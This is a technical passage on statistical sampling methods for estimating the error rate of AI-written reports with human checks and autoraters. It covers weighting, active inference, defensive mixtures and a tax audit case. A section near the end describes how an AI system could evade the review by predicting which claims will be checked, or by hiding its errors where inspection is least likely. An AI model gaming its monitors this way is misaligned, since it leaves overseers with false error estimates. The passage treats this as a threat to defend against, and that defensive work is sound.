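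Very small inclusion probabilities can make the usual confidence interval unreliable, because it assumes that estimates from repeated draws follow a bell curve. Ma and Wang show that if probabilities near zero are common enough, the estimates follow a different, often lopsided distribution, no matter how large the sample is. They instead build intervals by repeatedly drawing smaller samples from the data.

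### Conditions for an unbiased estimate

Every wrong claim needs an inclusion probability above zero. If the reviewer never checks low-risk claims, the estimate for the report on hospital infections averages 60 errors instead of 72, and it would still average 60 if the low-risk group contained 60 errors instead of 12. A claim that the splitting software overlooked also has a probability of zero, because it isn't on the list from which claims are sampled. Pinterest's system gives posts without a risk score a typical one, such as the day's median, so that new posts can still be selected.

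The reviewer must also know each claim's selection probability and record it before checking. Suppose someone retrains the risk model on the verdicts and then recalculates $\pi_i$ with the new scores. If the new model reclassifies every error found among the low-risk claims as high-risk, each will count as 4.3 errors instead of 16.6, and the estimated rate will average 6.3% instead of 7.2%. Dobi and colleagues therefore store the sampled posts with their original weights. When they update the risk model, they also compare the estimates from the old and new scores, which should agree apart from random variation.

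Unfinished checks change the probabilities too. If reviewers give up on a fifth of the selected claims, perhaps because they can't get the source, the real inclusion probabilities are a fifth lower than the recorded ones. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate then averages 5.8%. The Hájek version corrects for this if the abandoned claims are no more likely to be wrong than the others, because the sum of the weights in its denominator falls by the same proportion. If a missing source is a sign of an invented claim, both estimates are too low.

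Weighting works only if the claims are selected at random. *Large Language Model Hacking* also tests a strategy that checks the texts on which a model is least confident. Weighting can't correct the results of that strategy, or of the earlier plan to check the 100 riskiest claims. If the reviewer divided that plan's results by 23.4%, as though the software had drawn the claims at random, the 30 errors would become an estimated 128, an error rate of 12.8%. Redrawing a sample because it looks unrepresentative causes a similar problem, since the recorded probabilities describe only the first draw.

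Estimates of the error rate can be biased if the decision to stop checking depends on the results. Suppose 7.2% of claims are wrong, and a reviewer checks 50 at random, stopping if no more than two are wrong and otherwise checking another 50. The reviewer will stop early about 29% of the time, and the reported error rate in those cases will average 3.1%. Across all possible samples, the reported rate will average 6.6%, which is below the true rate.

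Some methods allow early stopping. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes one for auditors who use AI predictions to choose which transactions to examine. For each possible error rate, the method simulates a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets against that rate as results come in. If the rate is the true one, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler ever reaches 20 dollars is at most 5%. The interval at any moment contains every rate whose gambler has not yet reached 20 dollars. Because the 5% limit covers the whole sequence of checks, the auditor can stop whenever the interval is narrow enough. The interval is usually wider than one designed for a fixed number of checks.

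Finally, the verdicts have to be correct. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator estimates the number of claims that reviewers would mark as wrong if they checked the whole report. Dobi and colleagues give the resulting rate as

$$r\theta + f(1-\theta),$$

where $\theta$ is the true error rate, $r$ is the share of errors that reviewers catch and $f$ is the share of correct claims that they wrongly reject. When errors are rare, $f$ matters most. If reviewers wrongly reject 2% of correct claims, the 588 correct claims in the low-risk group add about 12 false errors to the estimate, as many as the group really contains.

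Mistakes on low-risk claims also carry the largest weights. When an alert suggests a rise in violations, Pinterest has experts recheck the posts that most influenced the estimate. This can remove false alarms, but rechecking only the posts marked as violations leaves missed violations in place, so it can only lower the estimate. Rechecking a random sample of all verdicts would catch both kinds of mistake. The formula also assumes that $r$ and $f$ are the same for every claim, which fails if reviewers judge a claim more harshly because they know it was chosen based on its risk score.

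## Combining human checks with automatic verdicts on every claim

So far, automatic scores have mainly been used to choose which claims a reviewer checks, but they can also help estimate the error rate. An autorater's verdicts on every claim give a first estimate, and the human checks measure how far off it is.

### The difference estimator

Let $f_i$ be the autorater's verdict on claim $i$, with 1 for wrong and 0 for right, and let $y_i$ be the human verdict. The *difference estimator* is

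$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\ \text{checked}} \frac{y_i - f_i}{\pi_i}.$$

The first term is the error rate according to the autorater. The second is a Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the difference between human and automatic verdicts.

Suppose an autorater judges all 1,000 claims in the report on hospital infections. It catches 36 of the 72 errors, misses the other 36, and wrongly flags 14 correct claims. Its own estimate is 50 errors, or 5.0%. The reviewer checks each claim with a probability of 10% and finds 8 errors, of which the autorater had caught 5 and missed 3. The reviewer also finds 1 false alarm. The difference estimate is

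$$50 + \frac{3}{0.1} - \frac{1}{0.1} = 70 \text{ errors, or } 7.0\%.$$

Without the autorater, the 8 errors would give an estimate of 8.0%. That is too high because the sample happened to include 5 of the errors the autorater had caught, compared with an average of 3.6. This chance excess doesn't affect the difference estimator, because its first term already counts every flagged claim.

Over repeated draws, the second term averages to $\frac{1}{N}\sum (y_i - f_i)$. Adding the first term cancels every $f_i$, so the average estimate equals the true error rate, however biased the autorater is.

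The autorater does affect the precision. With independent draws, the variance of the estimated number of errors is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} (y_i - f_i)^2\left(\frac{1}{\pi_i} - 1\right),$$

so only disagreements contribute. The example has 50 of them (36 misses and 14 false alarms), compared with 72 errors. The standard error falls from 2.55 percentage points to 2.12, which would take about 138 checks without the autorater.

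Under this formula, raw verdicts help only if the autorater's correct flags outnumber its false alarms. With 60 false alarms instead of 14, there would be 96 disagreements, and the standard error would rise to 2.94 points. Multiplying each verdict by a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 fixes this. The best $\lambda$ here is the share of flagged claims that are really wrong. That share is 0.375 with 60 false alarms, which lowers the standard error to 2.29 points, and 0.72 with 14, which gives a standard error of 2.04 points. Any $\lambda$ chosen before the checks leaves the estimate unbiased.

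### Checking where the autorater is likely to be wrong

The variance formula also changes which claims are worth checking. By the same argument as for the square-root rule, the best inclusion probability is

$$\pi_i \propto \sqrt{E\left[(y_i - f_i)^2\right]},$$

which is the typical size of the autorater's error on that claim. If $f_i$ is a calibrated probability instead of a yes-or-no verdict, this equals $\sqrt{f_i(1-f_i)}$. It peaks at 50% and is small at both ends. The table compares it with the square-root rule and with triage, which checks the riskiest claims first. The last two columns give inclusion probabilities relative to a claim with a 50% chance of being wrong.

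| Chance that the claim is wrong | Place in the queue for triage | Measuring without the autorater's verdicts | Measuring with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5th | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 10% | 4th | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 3rd | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 2nd | 1.34 | 0.60 |
| 98% | 1st | 1.40 | 0.28 |

A claim that is 98% likely to be wrong is the top priority for someone correcting the report. But someone measuring the error rate has no more reason to check it than a claim that is 2% likely to be wrong, because the autorater has already counted it almost correctly.

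The two goals lead to different plans for the 50 flagged claims in the example. To find errors, the reviewer would check all 50 and draw another 50 from the rest, finding about 38 errors in total. To measure the error rate, the reviewer would first replace each verdict with the probability that the claim is wrong, which is 72% for flagged claims and 3.8% for the others. The best plan then puts about 11 checks on flagged claims and 89 on the other 950, which contain the errors that the automatic verdicts missed. This plan finds about 11 errors and estimates the error rate with a standard error of 1.93 percentage points.

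Rounding probabilities to yes or no can discard all of this information. In the original three risk groups, even high-risk claims are only 30% likely to be wrong. An autorater that gave the more likely verdict would call every claim right, so every $f_i$ would be 0 and the difference estimator would reduce to the Horvitz–Thompson estimator.

### From survey sampling to active statistical inference

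Survey statisticians used this idea long before language models. *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) cites Cassel and colleagues (1976) for the general form of the estimator. In 1994, Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao published a version for missing data that biostatisticians call augmented inverse probability weighting.

Angelopoulos and colleagues brought the approach to machine learning in 2023 as *prediction-powered inference* (PPI). They assumed a small random sample with human labels and a much larger set with only a model's predictions. A later version, PPI++, chooses $\lambda$ from the data. As Ling, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Bayes Rebiasing*, write it, the estimate is a weighted average of the plain human average and the fully corrected one:

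$$(1-\lambda)\,\bar y + \lambda\,\hat p_{\text{PPI}}.$$

PPI takes the random sample as given. Zrnic and Candès's method, *active statistical inference*, uses the model's uncertainty to decide which labels to collect. PPI is the special case in which every item has the same inclusion probability. They tested the method on data where all the labels were known. In one test, a model used people's age, education, party and other details to predict whether they approved of Joe Biden's or Donald Trump's messaging after the 2020 US election. The table shows how many fewer labels active inference needed for a confidence interval of the same width.

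| Quantity estimated | Saving over random labels alone | Saving over PPI |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of Biden's messaging | over 85% | about 25% |
| Approval of Trump's messaging | over 70% | about 25% |
| Link between age and income | about 80% | over 60% |
| Link between two protein properties | over 75% | 20–25% |

In three of the four rows, most of the saving in labels comes from using predictions at all. For Biden's approval, the figures imply that PPI alone would save about 80% of the labels. Choosing carefully which items to label then saves a quarter of the rest.

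A reviewer of AI output should expect smaller savings than in the survey. Party membership is a good predictor of whether someone approves of a politician, but the risk groups in the report on hospital infections explain only about 11% of the variation in verdicts. The survey model was also trained on answers from half of the respondents, and the savings don't take those answers into account.

Several papers from 2026 extend the method. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for choosing, under a single budget, which items people should label and which of several autoraters, differing in price and accuracy, should judge each item. Wang and colleagues' version covers statistics based on pairs of items, such as the AUROC of a risk score. For these statistics, the best items to label are those where a wrong prediction would most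 distort comparisons with other items, and they may not be the items with the most doubtful predictions.

Ling and colleagues consider many related estimates, such as the error rates of many reports judged by one autorater. Correcting each report separately removes the bias but adds noise, so their method estimates how large the autorater's bias usually is and applies only part of each correction. Suppose the bias is centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1 point across reports, and the checks on one report measure it with a standard error of 2 points. The method would apply a fifth of the measured correction, reducing the standard error from 2 points to about 0.9. This works well on average but poorly for a report with an unusually large bias. In the report on hospital infections, where the autorater's estimate is 2.2 points too low, the corrected estimate would average 5.4% instead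 of the true 7.2%.

### When early verdicts steer later checks

A reviewer who finds three errors in claims about intensive care may want to check more claims on that topic. Fixed inclusion probabilities don't allow this, but other sampling methods can use early verdicts to choose later checks and still give unbiased estimates.

When claims arrive in sequence, such as the steps in an agent's log, the software can retrain its model on all the human verdicts so far, provided that it sets $f_i$ and $\pi_i$ for the next claim before anyone checks it. Each claim's contribution to the estimate is then unbiased given everything that came before. Zrnic and Candès tried this with a survey model initially trained on only 10 answers. Without retraining, selecting people by the model's uncertainty could do worse than selecting them at random. With retraining after every 100 new answers, the method needed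 about 30% fewer answers than PPI for the question about Biden and 35% fewer for the one about Trump.

*Active testing*, which Kossen and colleagues introduced, instead picks one item at a time from the whole pool. A second model, the *surrogate*, predicts how badly the tested model will do on each unlabelled item. The software draws an item at random, with probabilities based on those predictions. A person labels the item, and the surrogate can learn from the label before the next draw.

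Under this procedure, a claim's chance of being checked depends on earlier verdicts, so no claim has a fixed inclusion probability. At step $m$, however, the software picks claim $i$ from the unchecked claims with a known probability $q_m(i)$. Farquhar and colleagues build an unbiased estimate from these probabilities. At each step, the reviewer knows how many errors have been found so far and estimates the number among the remaining claims by dividing the new verdict (1 if the claim is wrong, 0 if it is right) by its $q_m$. Suppose the reviewer has found 5 errors in 40 claims, and the next claim had a 0.4% chance of being picked. The estimated total is $5 + 1/0.004 = 255$ errors if that claim is wrong and 5 if it is right.

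Each of these estimates is unbiased but extremely noisy, so the method averages them over all the steps. A plain average gives early verdicts too much influence. With 100 uniform draws from 1,000 claims, the first verdict would have a weight of 1.10 and the last 0.90, although neither is more informative. The *levelled unbiased risk estimator*, or $R_{\text{LURE}}$, removes this imbalance. For $n$ checks it is

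$$\hat R_{\text{LURE}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n} v_m\, y_{i_m}, \qquad v_m = 1 + \frac{N-n}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m(i_m)} - 1\right),$$

where $i_m$ is the claim picked at step $m$. There are $N-m+1$ unchecked claims at that point, so the fraction in the brackets compares a uniform chance of selection with the actual one. A claim picked with a uniform chance has a weight of exactly 1. If the first claim had twice the uniform chance, its weight is 0.55, and if it had half, its weight is 1.90. The estimate is unbiased as long as every unchecked claim has some chance of being picked at every step.

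The choice of $q_m$ matters as much as the weights. To estimate accuracy, Kossen and colleagues suggest picking items in proportion to their predicted chance of being wrong. For right-or-wrong verdicts, this is the proportional rule from the previous section, which was no more precise than uniform sampling. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) instead samples in proportion to the square root of the expected squared loss, which gives the square-root rule for such verdicts.

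### Active testing on language models

Retraining a surrogate after every label takes a lot of computation when the surrogate is a large language model. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, instead put a few labelled examples in the surrogate's prompt and then left it unchanged. The method loses most of its adaptivity this way, because later labels no longer affect the selection. On four text classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive, it still reduced the estimation error by a median of 32% compared with random selection. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters was enough to test a model with 70 billion.

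The method did badly in one case, where the 70-billion-parameter model served as the surrogate for testing itself on film reviews. The researchers checked the 45 reviews where the model's predictions disagreed most strongly with the labels and found that 75% of the labels were wrong. When they removed the reviews with large disagreements, the problem disappeared. It probably arose because the surrogate was confident about these reviews and rarely picked them, so each wrong label that entered the sample had a large weight.

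These tasks ask for a single label. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested models that write out their reasoning before answering exam-style questions. $R_{\text{LURE}}$ did not beat uniform sampling on any of four benchmarks. The team first suspected the uncertainty signal, which measured doubt about wording as well as meaning. Replacing it with semantic entropy, which ignores differences in wording, did not help. They attribute the failure to the weights, because the surrogate was often confident about questions that were hard for the tested model. These questions were rarely picked, so they got large weights when they were picked and dominated the estimate.

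One method sorts questions into five groups by semantic entropy and samples each group separately. It needed 22.9% fewer labels on average than uniform sampling. The quota formula adds 0.75 to each group's predicted standard deviation. That deviation is at most 0.5, so before rounding, no group's sampling rate can exceed 1.67 times another's. Much of the method's safety probably comes from staying this close to proportional allocation, which samples every group at the same rate.

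An autorater can also make $R_{\text{LURE}}$ less sensitive to a poor surrogate. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues replace each verdict $y_i$ with $y_i - \lambda(f_i - \bar f)$, where $f_i$ is the autorater's verdict and $\bar f$ is its average over the whole pool, and apply the same weights. This leaves less variation for the weights to magnify. They tested the method with 500 labels on four tabular datasets and two image datasets, but not on language models. Random selection beat plain $R_{\text{LURE}}$ on both image datasets. The combined method beat random selection on all six datasets with $\lambda = 0.5$, but only matched it on one image dataset with $\lambda = 1$.

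### Fitting the correction

The best $\lambda$ depends on the verdicts, but calculating it from the checks themselves makes the estimate slightly biased and adds noise. When Ashouritaklimi and colleagues fitted $\lambda$ this way, the error sometimes rose early in a run, then settled as labels accumulated.

In the report on hospital infections, 100 uniform checks would include only about five flagged claims. The share of these found to be wrong would typically differ from the true share of 0.72 by about 0.2. An error of that size in a single $\lambda$ would raise the standard error only from 2.04 to about 2.08 points. Fitting a separate $\lambda$ in each of ten groups is much riskier, because many groups would have no flagged claims among those checked. A reviewer with verdicts from earlier reports can avoid this problem by using them to set $\lambda$ in advance.

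Even a well-chosen correction adds little if the reviewer has already used the same score to form groups. When every claim in a group has the same predicted risk, the sample's average prediction equals the group's, so there is nothing to correct. With the three risk groups, the difference estimator with its best inclusion probabilities has a standard error of 2.06 points, the same as a stratified sample with Neyman allocation.

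The AttributedQA and preference tests by Liu and colleagues show the same overlap in real data. Without score groups, a fitted correction cut the mean-squared error on the preference data by 5% to 38%, almost exactly as much as grouping by score did alone. With ten score groups and a separate fit in each, the correction raised the error by 3% to 9%, and even the best fixed correction could remove little of the remaining error. Sharing one coefficient across the groups and penalising large values made the correction nearly harmless, but it still did not reduce the error on the preference data.

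The correction helps more when the autorater's verdicts contain information that the groups don't. For example, an autorater that reads the cited sources could distinguish wrong claims from right ones within the medium-risk group, where the original score treats all 300 alike. The reviewer could then keep the groups and use the verdicts for the correction, or combine the verdicts with the original score and regroup the claims by the new score, which requires no correction.

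## Keeping a minimum chance of inspection for every segment

Weighted estimates stay unbiased when the risk score is wrong, but they can become too noisy to use. Suppose the score gives every low-risk claim in the report on hospital infections a 0.01% chance of being wrong, but 10% of them are wrong. The true error rate is then 12%. Under the square-root rule, each low-risk claim has about a 0.6% chance of being checked, so the reviewer will check only about 4 of the 600 low-risk claims.

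In 68% of draws, the reviewer finds none of the 60 low-risk errors. The estimated error rate then averages 6.0%, with a reported standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, and the reviewer can't tell from the results that the true rate is twice as high. In the other draws, each low-risk error the reviewer finds adds almost 16 points to the estimate. Across all draws, the true standard error is 9.7 points, compared with 3.3 for uniform sampling.

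A *uniform floor* limits this damage by giving every claim a minimum inclusion probability, whatever its risk score.

### The defensive mixture

Let $q_i$ be the inclusion probability that the risk score suggests for claim $i$, and let $\lambda$ be a number between 0 and 1. The *defensive mixture* is

$$\pi_i = (1-\lambda)\,q_i + \lambda\,\frac{n}{N}.$$

The budget stays the same because the $q_i$ and the $\pi_i$ each sum to $n$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the reviewer in effect spreads 20 of the 100 checks evenly over the report and allocates the other 80 by score. Every claim therefore has at least a 2% chance of being checked.

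Since $\pi_i$ is at least $\lambda n/N$, no weight can exceed $N/(\lambda n)$, which is 50 here. It follows that

$$\sum_i \frac{y_i^2}{\pi_i} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_i y_i^2\,\frac{N}{n}.$$

The sum on the right is the value under uniform sampling, so a bad score can multiply it by at most $1/\lambda$. The variance is each sum minus $\sum y_i^2$, so the worst possible ratio of variances is slightly larger than $1/\lambda$. For the report on hospital infections with $\lambda = 0.2$, the standard error is at most 2.3 times that of uniform sampling.

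The mixture also keeps most of the benefit of a good score. Since $\pi_i$ is at least $(1-\lambda)q_i$, the same sum is at most $1/(1-\lambda)$ times its value under purely risk-based sampling. With $\lambda = 0.2$, that factor is 1.25.

Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, proposed this design for computer simulations of rare events. One application was a model of an electric utility's oil stocks, which ran out in about 0.3% of simulated winters. To study shortages, the simulation had to generate them much more often than they really occur and then give them less weight. Without a mixture, this oversampling would have made estimates of other quantities, such as the cost of holding the oil, about 20 times less efficient than ordinary simulation, even with a more stable estimator than the usual weighted average. With half the runs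 drawn from the ordinary distribution, the same estimator was about as efficient as ordinary simulation for those quantities and 238 times as efficient for the average cost of shortages.

A reviewer may also want several estimates from one set of checks, such as the overall error rate, the rate in tables and the rate of errors that could harm a patient. A risk score designed for one of these may work poorly for the others. The bound holds for all of them because it doesn't assume which claims are wrong.

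A claim's weight should depend only on $\pi_i$, not on whether the uniform or the risk-based part of the mixture selected it. Owen (2018) points out in *Monte Carlo* that weighting by the part that selected the claim gives higher variance.

Owen also warns that a defensive mixture can give a less precise estimate than a very good score used alone. Suppose the reviewer used a perfect score to check all 72 errors and used the other 28 checks elsewhere. The estimate would then have no sampling error. With $\lambda = 0.2$, each error would have an 82% chance of selection, and the standard error would be 0.4 points.

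Owen and Zhou (2000), in *Safe and Effective Importance Sampling*, reduce this loss by using the fact that the reviewer knows $q_i$ for every claim. If the weighted total of $q_i$ in the sample is higher than its known total for the report, the draw favoured risky claims, and the estimated number of errors is probably too high. The correction multiplies the excess in $q_i$ by a fitted coefficient and subtracts the result from the estimated number of errors. It has the same form as the difference estimator, with $q_i$ in place of the autorater's verdict. With the best coefficient, the variance is no higher than if the reviewer had used only the draws from the better part of the mixture. For $\lambda = 0.2$ and 100 independent draws, the estimate is therefore at least as precise as one from the 80 risk-based draws alone or the 20 uniform draws alone.

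### How much of the budget to spread evenly

The table shows the standard error in percentage points for several values of $\lambda$, using the square-root rule for $q_i$. The last column shows the case where low-risk claims are scored as having a 0.01% chance of being wrong, but 10% of them are wrong.

| $\lambda$ | Largest possible weight | Scores right | Low-risk score badly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
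| 0 | no limit | 2.19 | 9.7 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 2.19 | 6.3 |
| 0.2 | 50 | 2.20 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 2.27 | 3.7 |
| 1 (uniform) | 10 | 2.55 | 3.3 |

The floor adds little error when the scores are right. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.2 to 0.5 increases the error by 0.07 points in that case and reduces it by 1.3 points when the score is badly wrong. If a reviewer thinks there is a 1 in 40 chance that the score is this wrong, $\lambda = 0.5$ has about the same expected squared error as 0.2, and a lower one if the chance is higher. Uniform sampling would be worthwhile only if the chance were above about one in three.

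Hesterberg generally uses a $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 0.5, with higher values when the sampling rule is a poor guide or is used for many estimates. Owen suggests 1/10 or 1/2. A new risk score that nobody has tested on the current system probably needs a $\lambda$ near 0.5.

The same approach works with several risk scores. Suppose a reviewer has one score based on the model's confidence and another from an autorater, and doesn't know which is better. The reviewer could use each score to choose 40% of the checks and spread the remaining 20% evenly across all segments. *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling* (He and Owen, 2014) shows how to optimise these shares and why setting a minimum for each adds little variance. With two sampling rules and Owen and Zhou's correction, requiring at least 10 of 100 draws from each rule raises the variance by at most 12.5% compared with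 the best possible shares.

### Robust active inference

The reviewer can also estimate a good $\lambda$ from data. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) do this for the difference estimator in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*.

The method begins with a path between two sampling rules. At one end ($\lambda = 0$) is active sampling, with probabilities based on the model's uncertainty. At the other ($\lambda = 1$) is uniform sampling. Every point on the path has the same expected number of checks. A straight path is just the defensive mixture, but Li and colleagues recommend a *geometric path*, which was the best of the three they compared on survey data. It makes $\pi_i$ proportional to

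$$q_i^{\,1-\lambda}\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\lambda}.$$

The geometric path has no fixed minimum inclusion probability. In the example with the badly wrong score, its halfway point gives low-risk claims an inclusion probability of 3.3%, compared with 5.3% on the straight path. If the score were another hundred times lower, the geometric probability would fall to 1.2%, while the straight path's would stay above 5%. A reviewer who wants the $1/\lambda$ bound therefore needs the straight path or a separate minimum.

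The next step is to estimate the best point on the path. Let $\hat e_i^2$ be the predicted squared difference between the human and automatic verdicts on claim $i$. The software tries many values of $\lambda$ and keeps the one that minimises

$$\sum_i \frac{\hat e_i^2}{\pi_i(\lambda)}.$$

The predictions can come from earlier verdicts or from a *burn-in*, a first batch of labels that counts towards the budget.

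This step cannot detect errors in its own predictions. If the active rule already makes $\pi_i$ proportional to $\hat e_i$, it is the best rule according to those predictions, so the calculation always returns $\lambda = 0$. In the example with the badly wrong score, the standard error would return to 9.7 points.

Li and colleagues therefore add a *minimax* guard, which chooses the $\lambda$ that does best in the worst case. It assumes that each $\hat e_i^2$ may be off by some amount $\epsilon_i$, with $\sqrt{\sum \epsilon_i^2}$ no larger than a limit $c$. The worst case puts the largest mistakes on the claims with the smallest inclusion probabilities, and the quantity to minimise becomes

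$$\sum_i \frac{\hat e_i^2}{\pi_i(\lambda)} + c\,\sqrt{\sum_i \frac{1}{\pi_i(\lambda)^2}}.$$

The second term penalises small inclusion probabilities. With $c = 0$ it vanishes, and as $c$ grows the best $\lambda$ approaches 1.

We can apply the guard to the same example on the straight path. There is no autorater, so $\hat e_i^2$ is the predicted risk. The score is too low by about 0.1 on each of 600 claims, so $c$ must be about $0.1 \times \sqrt{600} \approx 2.4$ to allow for the mistake. This gives a $\lambda$ of about 0.8 and a standard error of 3.3 points. Even a $c$ one tenth as large gives a $\lambda$ of about 0.43 and a standard error of 3.8 points. With the original, correct scores, a $c$ of 2.4 would raise the standard error only from 2.19 to about 2.3 points.

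Li and colleagues tested the method on the Pew Research Center post-election survey that Zrnic and Candès had used, again estimating approval of Joe Biden's messaging. When they trained the predictive model on little data, active sampling gave noisier estimates than uniform sampling, and the robust method did better than both. They also varied the size of the burn-in. With a small burn-in, active sampling was again much worse than uniform sampling, and the guard moved the robust method close to uniform sampling. As the burn-in grew and the error predictions improved, the robust method moved back towards active sampling. It did at least as well as both alternatives at every burn-in size.

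The same pattern appeared in estimates of the link between age and income in Californian census data. Three text tasks used GPT-4o's labels and stated confidence to measure political bias in articles, politeness in online requests and misinformation in headlines. Sampling by stated confidence often gave wide intervals, because GPT-4o had given some wrong labels high confidence. The robust method was essentially never worse than uniform or active sampling, and sometimes much better than both.

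One simulation with 7,000 items and 1,400 labels used error predictions that were half the true value in one region and too high elsewhere. Active sampling was then as precise as uniform sampling with 1,213 labels, a loss of 13.3%, and robust sampling was as precise as uniform sampling with 1,491 labels, a gain of 6.5%.

The formal guarantee is weaker than these results suggest. Li and colleagues prove that the variance is no higher than at either end of the path, but only as the sample grows without limit and only if the estimated $\lambda$ approaches the best one. That normally requires the error predictions to become accurate. If the predictions stay wrong, protection depends on $c$, which they set by cross-validation (testing candidate values on held-out labels). They acknowledge that a poor choice of $c$ can put the rule too close to uniform sampling or too far from it.

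For a single report with 100 checks, the fixed mixture is probably better. A burn-in of 20 random claims would contain one or two errors, far too few to predict where the autorater fails. A team that checks similar reports every week could use the robust method with verdicts from earlier reports.

### Finding and measuring on one budget

The floor moves checks away from risky claims, so the reviewer finds fewer errors: about 11 instead of 12 under the square-root rule with $\lambda = 0.2$. A reviewer who mainly wants to correct the report could instead check 70 of the high-risk claims for certain and 30 of the other 930 claims at random, and would find about 23 errors. The reviewer could still estimate the error rate by adding the errors found among the 70 to an estimate for the other 930, but the standard error would be 3.8 points.

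The table compares this plan with others for the same 100 checks, assuming that the scores are right.

| Plan | Errors found, on average | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| The 100 riskiest claims | 30 | no valid estimate |
| 70 high-risk claims for certain, 30 others at random | 23 | 3.8 |
| Inclusion probabilities of 70%, 6% and 2% | 23 | 3.3 |
| 50 high-risk claims for certain, 50 others at random | 18 | 3.1 |
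| Probability proportional to risk | 17 | 2.55 |
| Square-root rule | 12 | 2.19 |
| Uniform | 7 | 2.55 |

Checking some claims for certain is an inefficient way to both find errors and measure the error rate. The plan with 70 certain checks leaves the other 30 high-risk claims with only a 3.2% chance of selection, although they contain about 9 errors. Giving all 100 a 70% chance finds just as many errors and measures the rate better.

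The earlier figure of 3.7 points for a 50–50 split came from the random half alone. Treating the results for segments that were certain to be checked as known reduces it to 3.1 points.

### The tax audit case

Henderson and colleagues tested whether one set of tax audits could both recover money and measure unpaid tax. Their method, *Adaptive Bin Sampling*, starts with a model's prediction of how much each audit would recover. An adjustable function then widens or narrows the differences between predictions. The method groups returns with similar transformed predictions into bins, picks bins with probabilities proportional to their average transformed prediction, and selects a random return from each chosen bin. It can also guarantee an audit for the returns with the highest predictions. Every bin can have a minimum probability, which works like the uniform floor. A Horvitz–Thompson-type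 weighted estimate then gives the average correction.

The table compares this method with random and greedy selection on the audits from 2006 to 2014. Bias and standard deviation are percentages of the true average correction. The last column combines the two into a typical total error.

| Method | Recovered | Bias | Standard deviation | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | $12.7m | 1.5 | 14.7 | 15 |
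| Greedy, model-based estimate | $43.6m | 16.4 | 8.8 | 19 |
| Greedy with 10% random, model-based estimate | $41.3m | 6.1 | 7.5 | 10 |
| Greedy with 10% random, estimate from the random part | $41.3m | 4.3 | 37.4 | 38 |
| Adaptive bins, more reward | $41.5m | 0.4 | 31.0 | 31 |
| Adaptive bins, less variance | $40.5m | 0.6 | 24.5 | 25 |

Compared with random audits, the last method recovered 3.2 times as much money, and its estimates had 1.7 times the standard deviation. It would need nearly three times as many audits to match the precision of random selection. It still measured unpaid tax much better than a separate random tenth of the audits did, for a similar amount of money. (Estimates from that random tenth are unbiased in theory. Henderson and colleagues attribute the 4.3% in the table to its small size.)

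The model-based estimate with 10% random audits has the smallest typical error, but it is biased. The researchers suggest that it varies less than the adaptive method's estimate because the model reuses audits from earlier years, which the adaptive method does not. They still consider estimates without a guarantee of unbiasedness unacceptable for many public uses. The strongest reason is that an agency could not calculate the 6.1% bias itself. The researchers could do so only because they had the outcome of every return, and the bias might be much larger in another population. A difference estimator could reduce the variance and keep the guarantee by combining the model's predictions with the adaptive method's known probabilities.

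The US Internal Revenue Service has since begun piloting an AI-based process for sampling research audits, according to a 2024 report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Auditors also miss some underpayments in the returns they examine, a problem that no sampling rule can solve. The same report shows that the agency's adjustment for these missed underpayments raises one part of its estimate of unpaid tax from $145 billion to $278 billion.

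### Keeping the draw unpredictable

The proof that the weighted estimate is unbiased assumes that selecting a claim for review doesn't affect whether the claim is correct. That assumption fails if the system under review can predict which claims will be selected. Suppose an AI system learns which claims the square-root rule has selected and corrects only those. It fixes about 12 of the 72 errors, so the reviewer finds none and estimates an error rate of 0% when the true rate is 6.0%.

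A system does less harm if it knows the selection probabilities than if it knows which claims will be drawn. If it can calculate its own risk scores, it can put its errors where $\pi_i$ is lowest, but the estimate remains unbiased as long as the draw is unpredictable. The floor limits what the system can gain this way, because with $\lambda = 0.2$ every error has at least a 2% chance of selection. If all 72 errors had that minimum chance, the standard error would be 5.9 points, and the reviewer would have a 23% chance of finding none of them. Under uniform sampling, all claims are equally likely to be checked, so the system can't lower its risk of detection by choosing where to put its errors. This is a reason to choose a larger $\lambda$ for a system that might try to avoid detection.

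The reviewer should therefore make the draw only after the output is final, as a tax agency does when it samples returns already filed. Software usually produces random numbers from a starting value called a seed, and anyone who knows the seed and the method can reproduce the draw. If the seed is fixed or based on the date, a system with access to the sampling code could work out the selection in advance. The reviewer can instead roll dice after the output is final to get a seed the system could not have known, and record it so that others can check the draw.

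Monitoring an agent while it works is harder, because the agent can react to being checked. If the software pauses before selected steps, the agent may learn to behave well whenever there is a pause. The software should decide whether to select a step only after the agent has committed to it, and any delay should be the same for selected and unselected steps.

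## Errors that the risk score rates as safe

A uniform floor gives every claim some chance of selection, but errors in claims with low risk scores are still the hardest to find. In the report on hospital infections, 12 of the 72 errors are in the low-risk group, where a reviewer following the square-root rule checks only 6% of the claims.

A risk score can miss four kinds of error. A *confident error* is a wrong claim that the score rates as safe, often because the model that wrote it gave it high confidence. An *unknown unknown* is a kind of error that nobody designed the score to catch. A *shared error* is one that an autorater misses because it has the same weakness as the model that wrote the report. An *omission* is a fact that the report should include but doesn't, so there is no claim to score.

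### Why checking only flagged claims hides the problem

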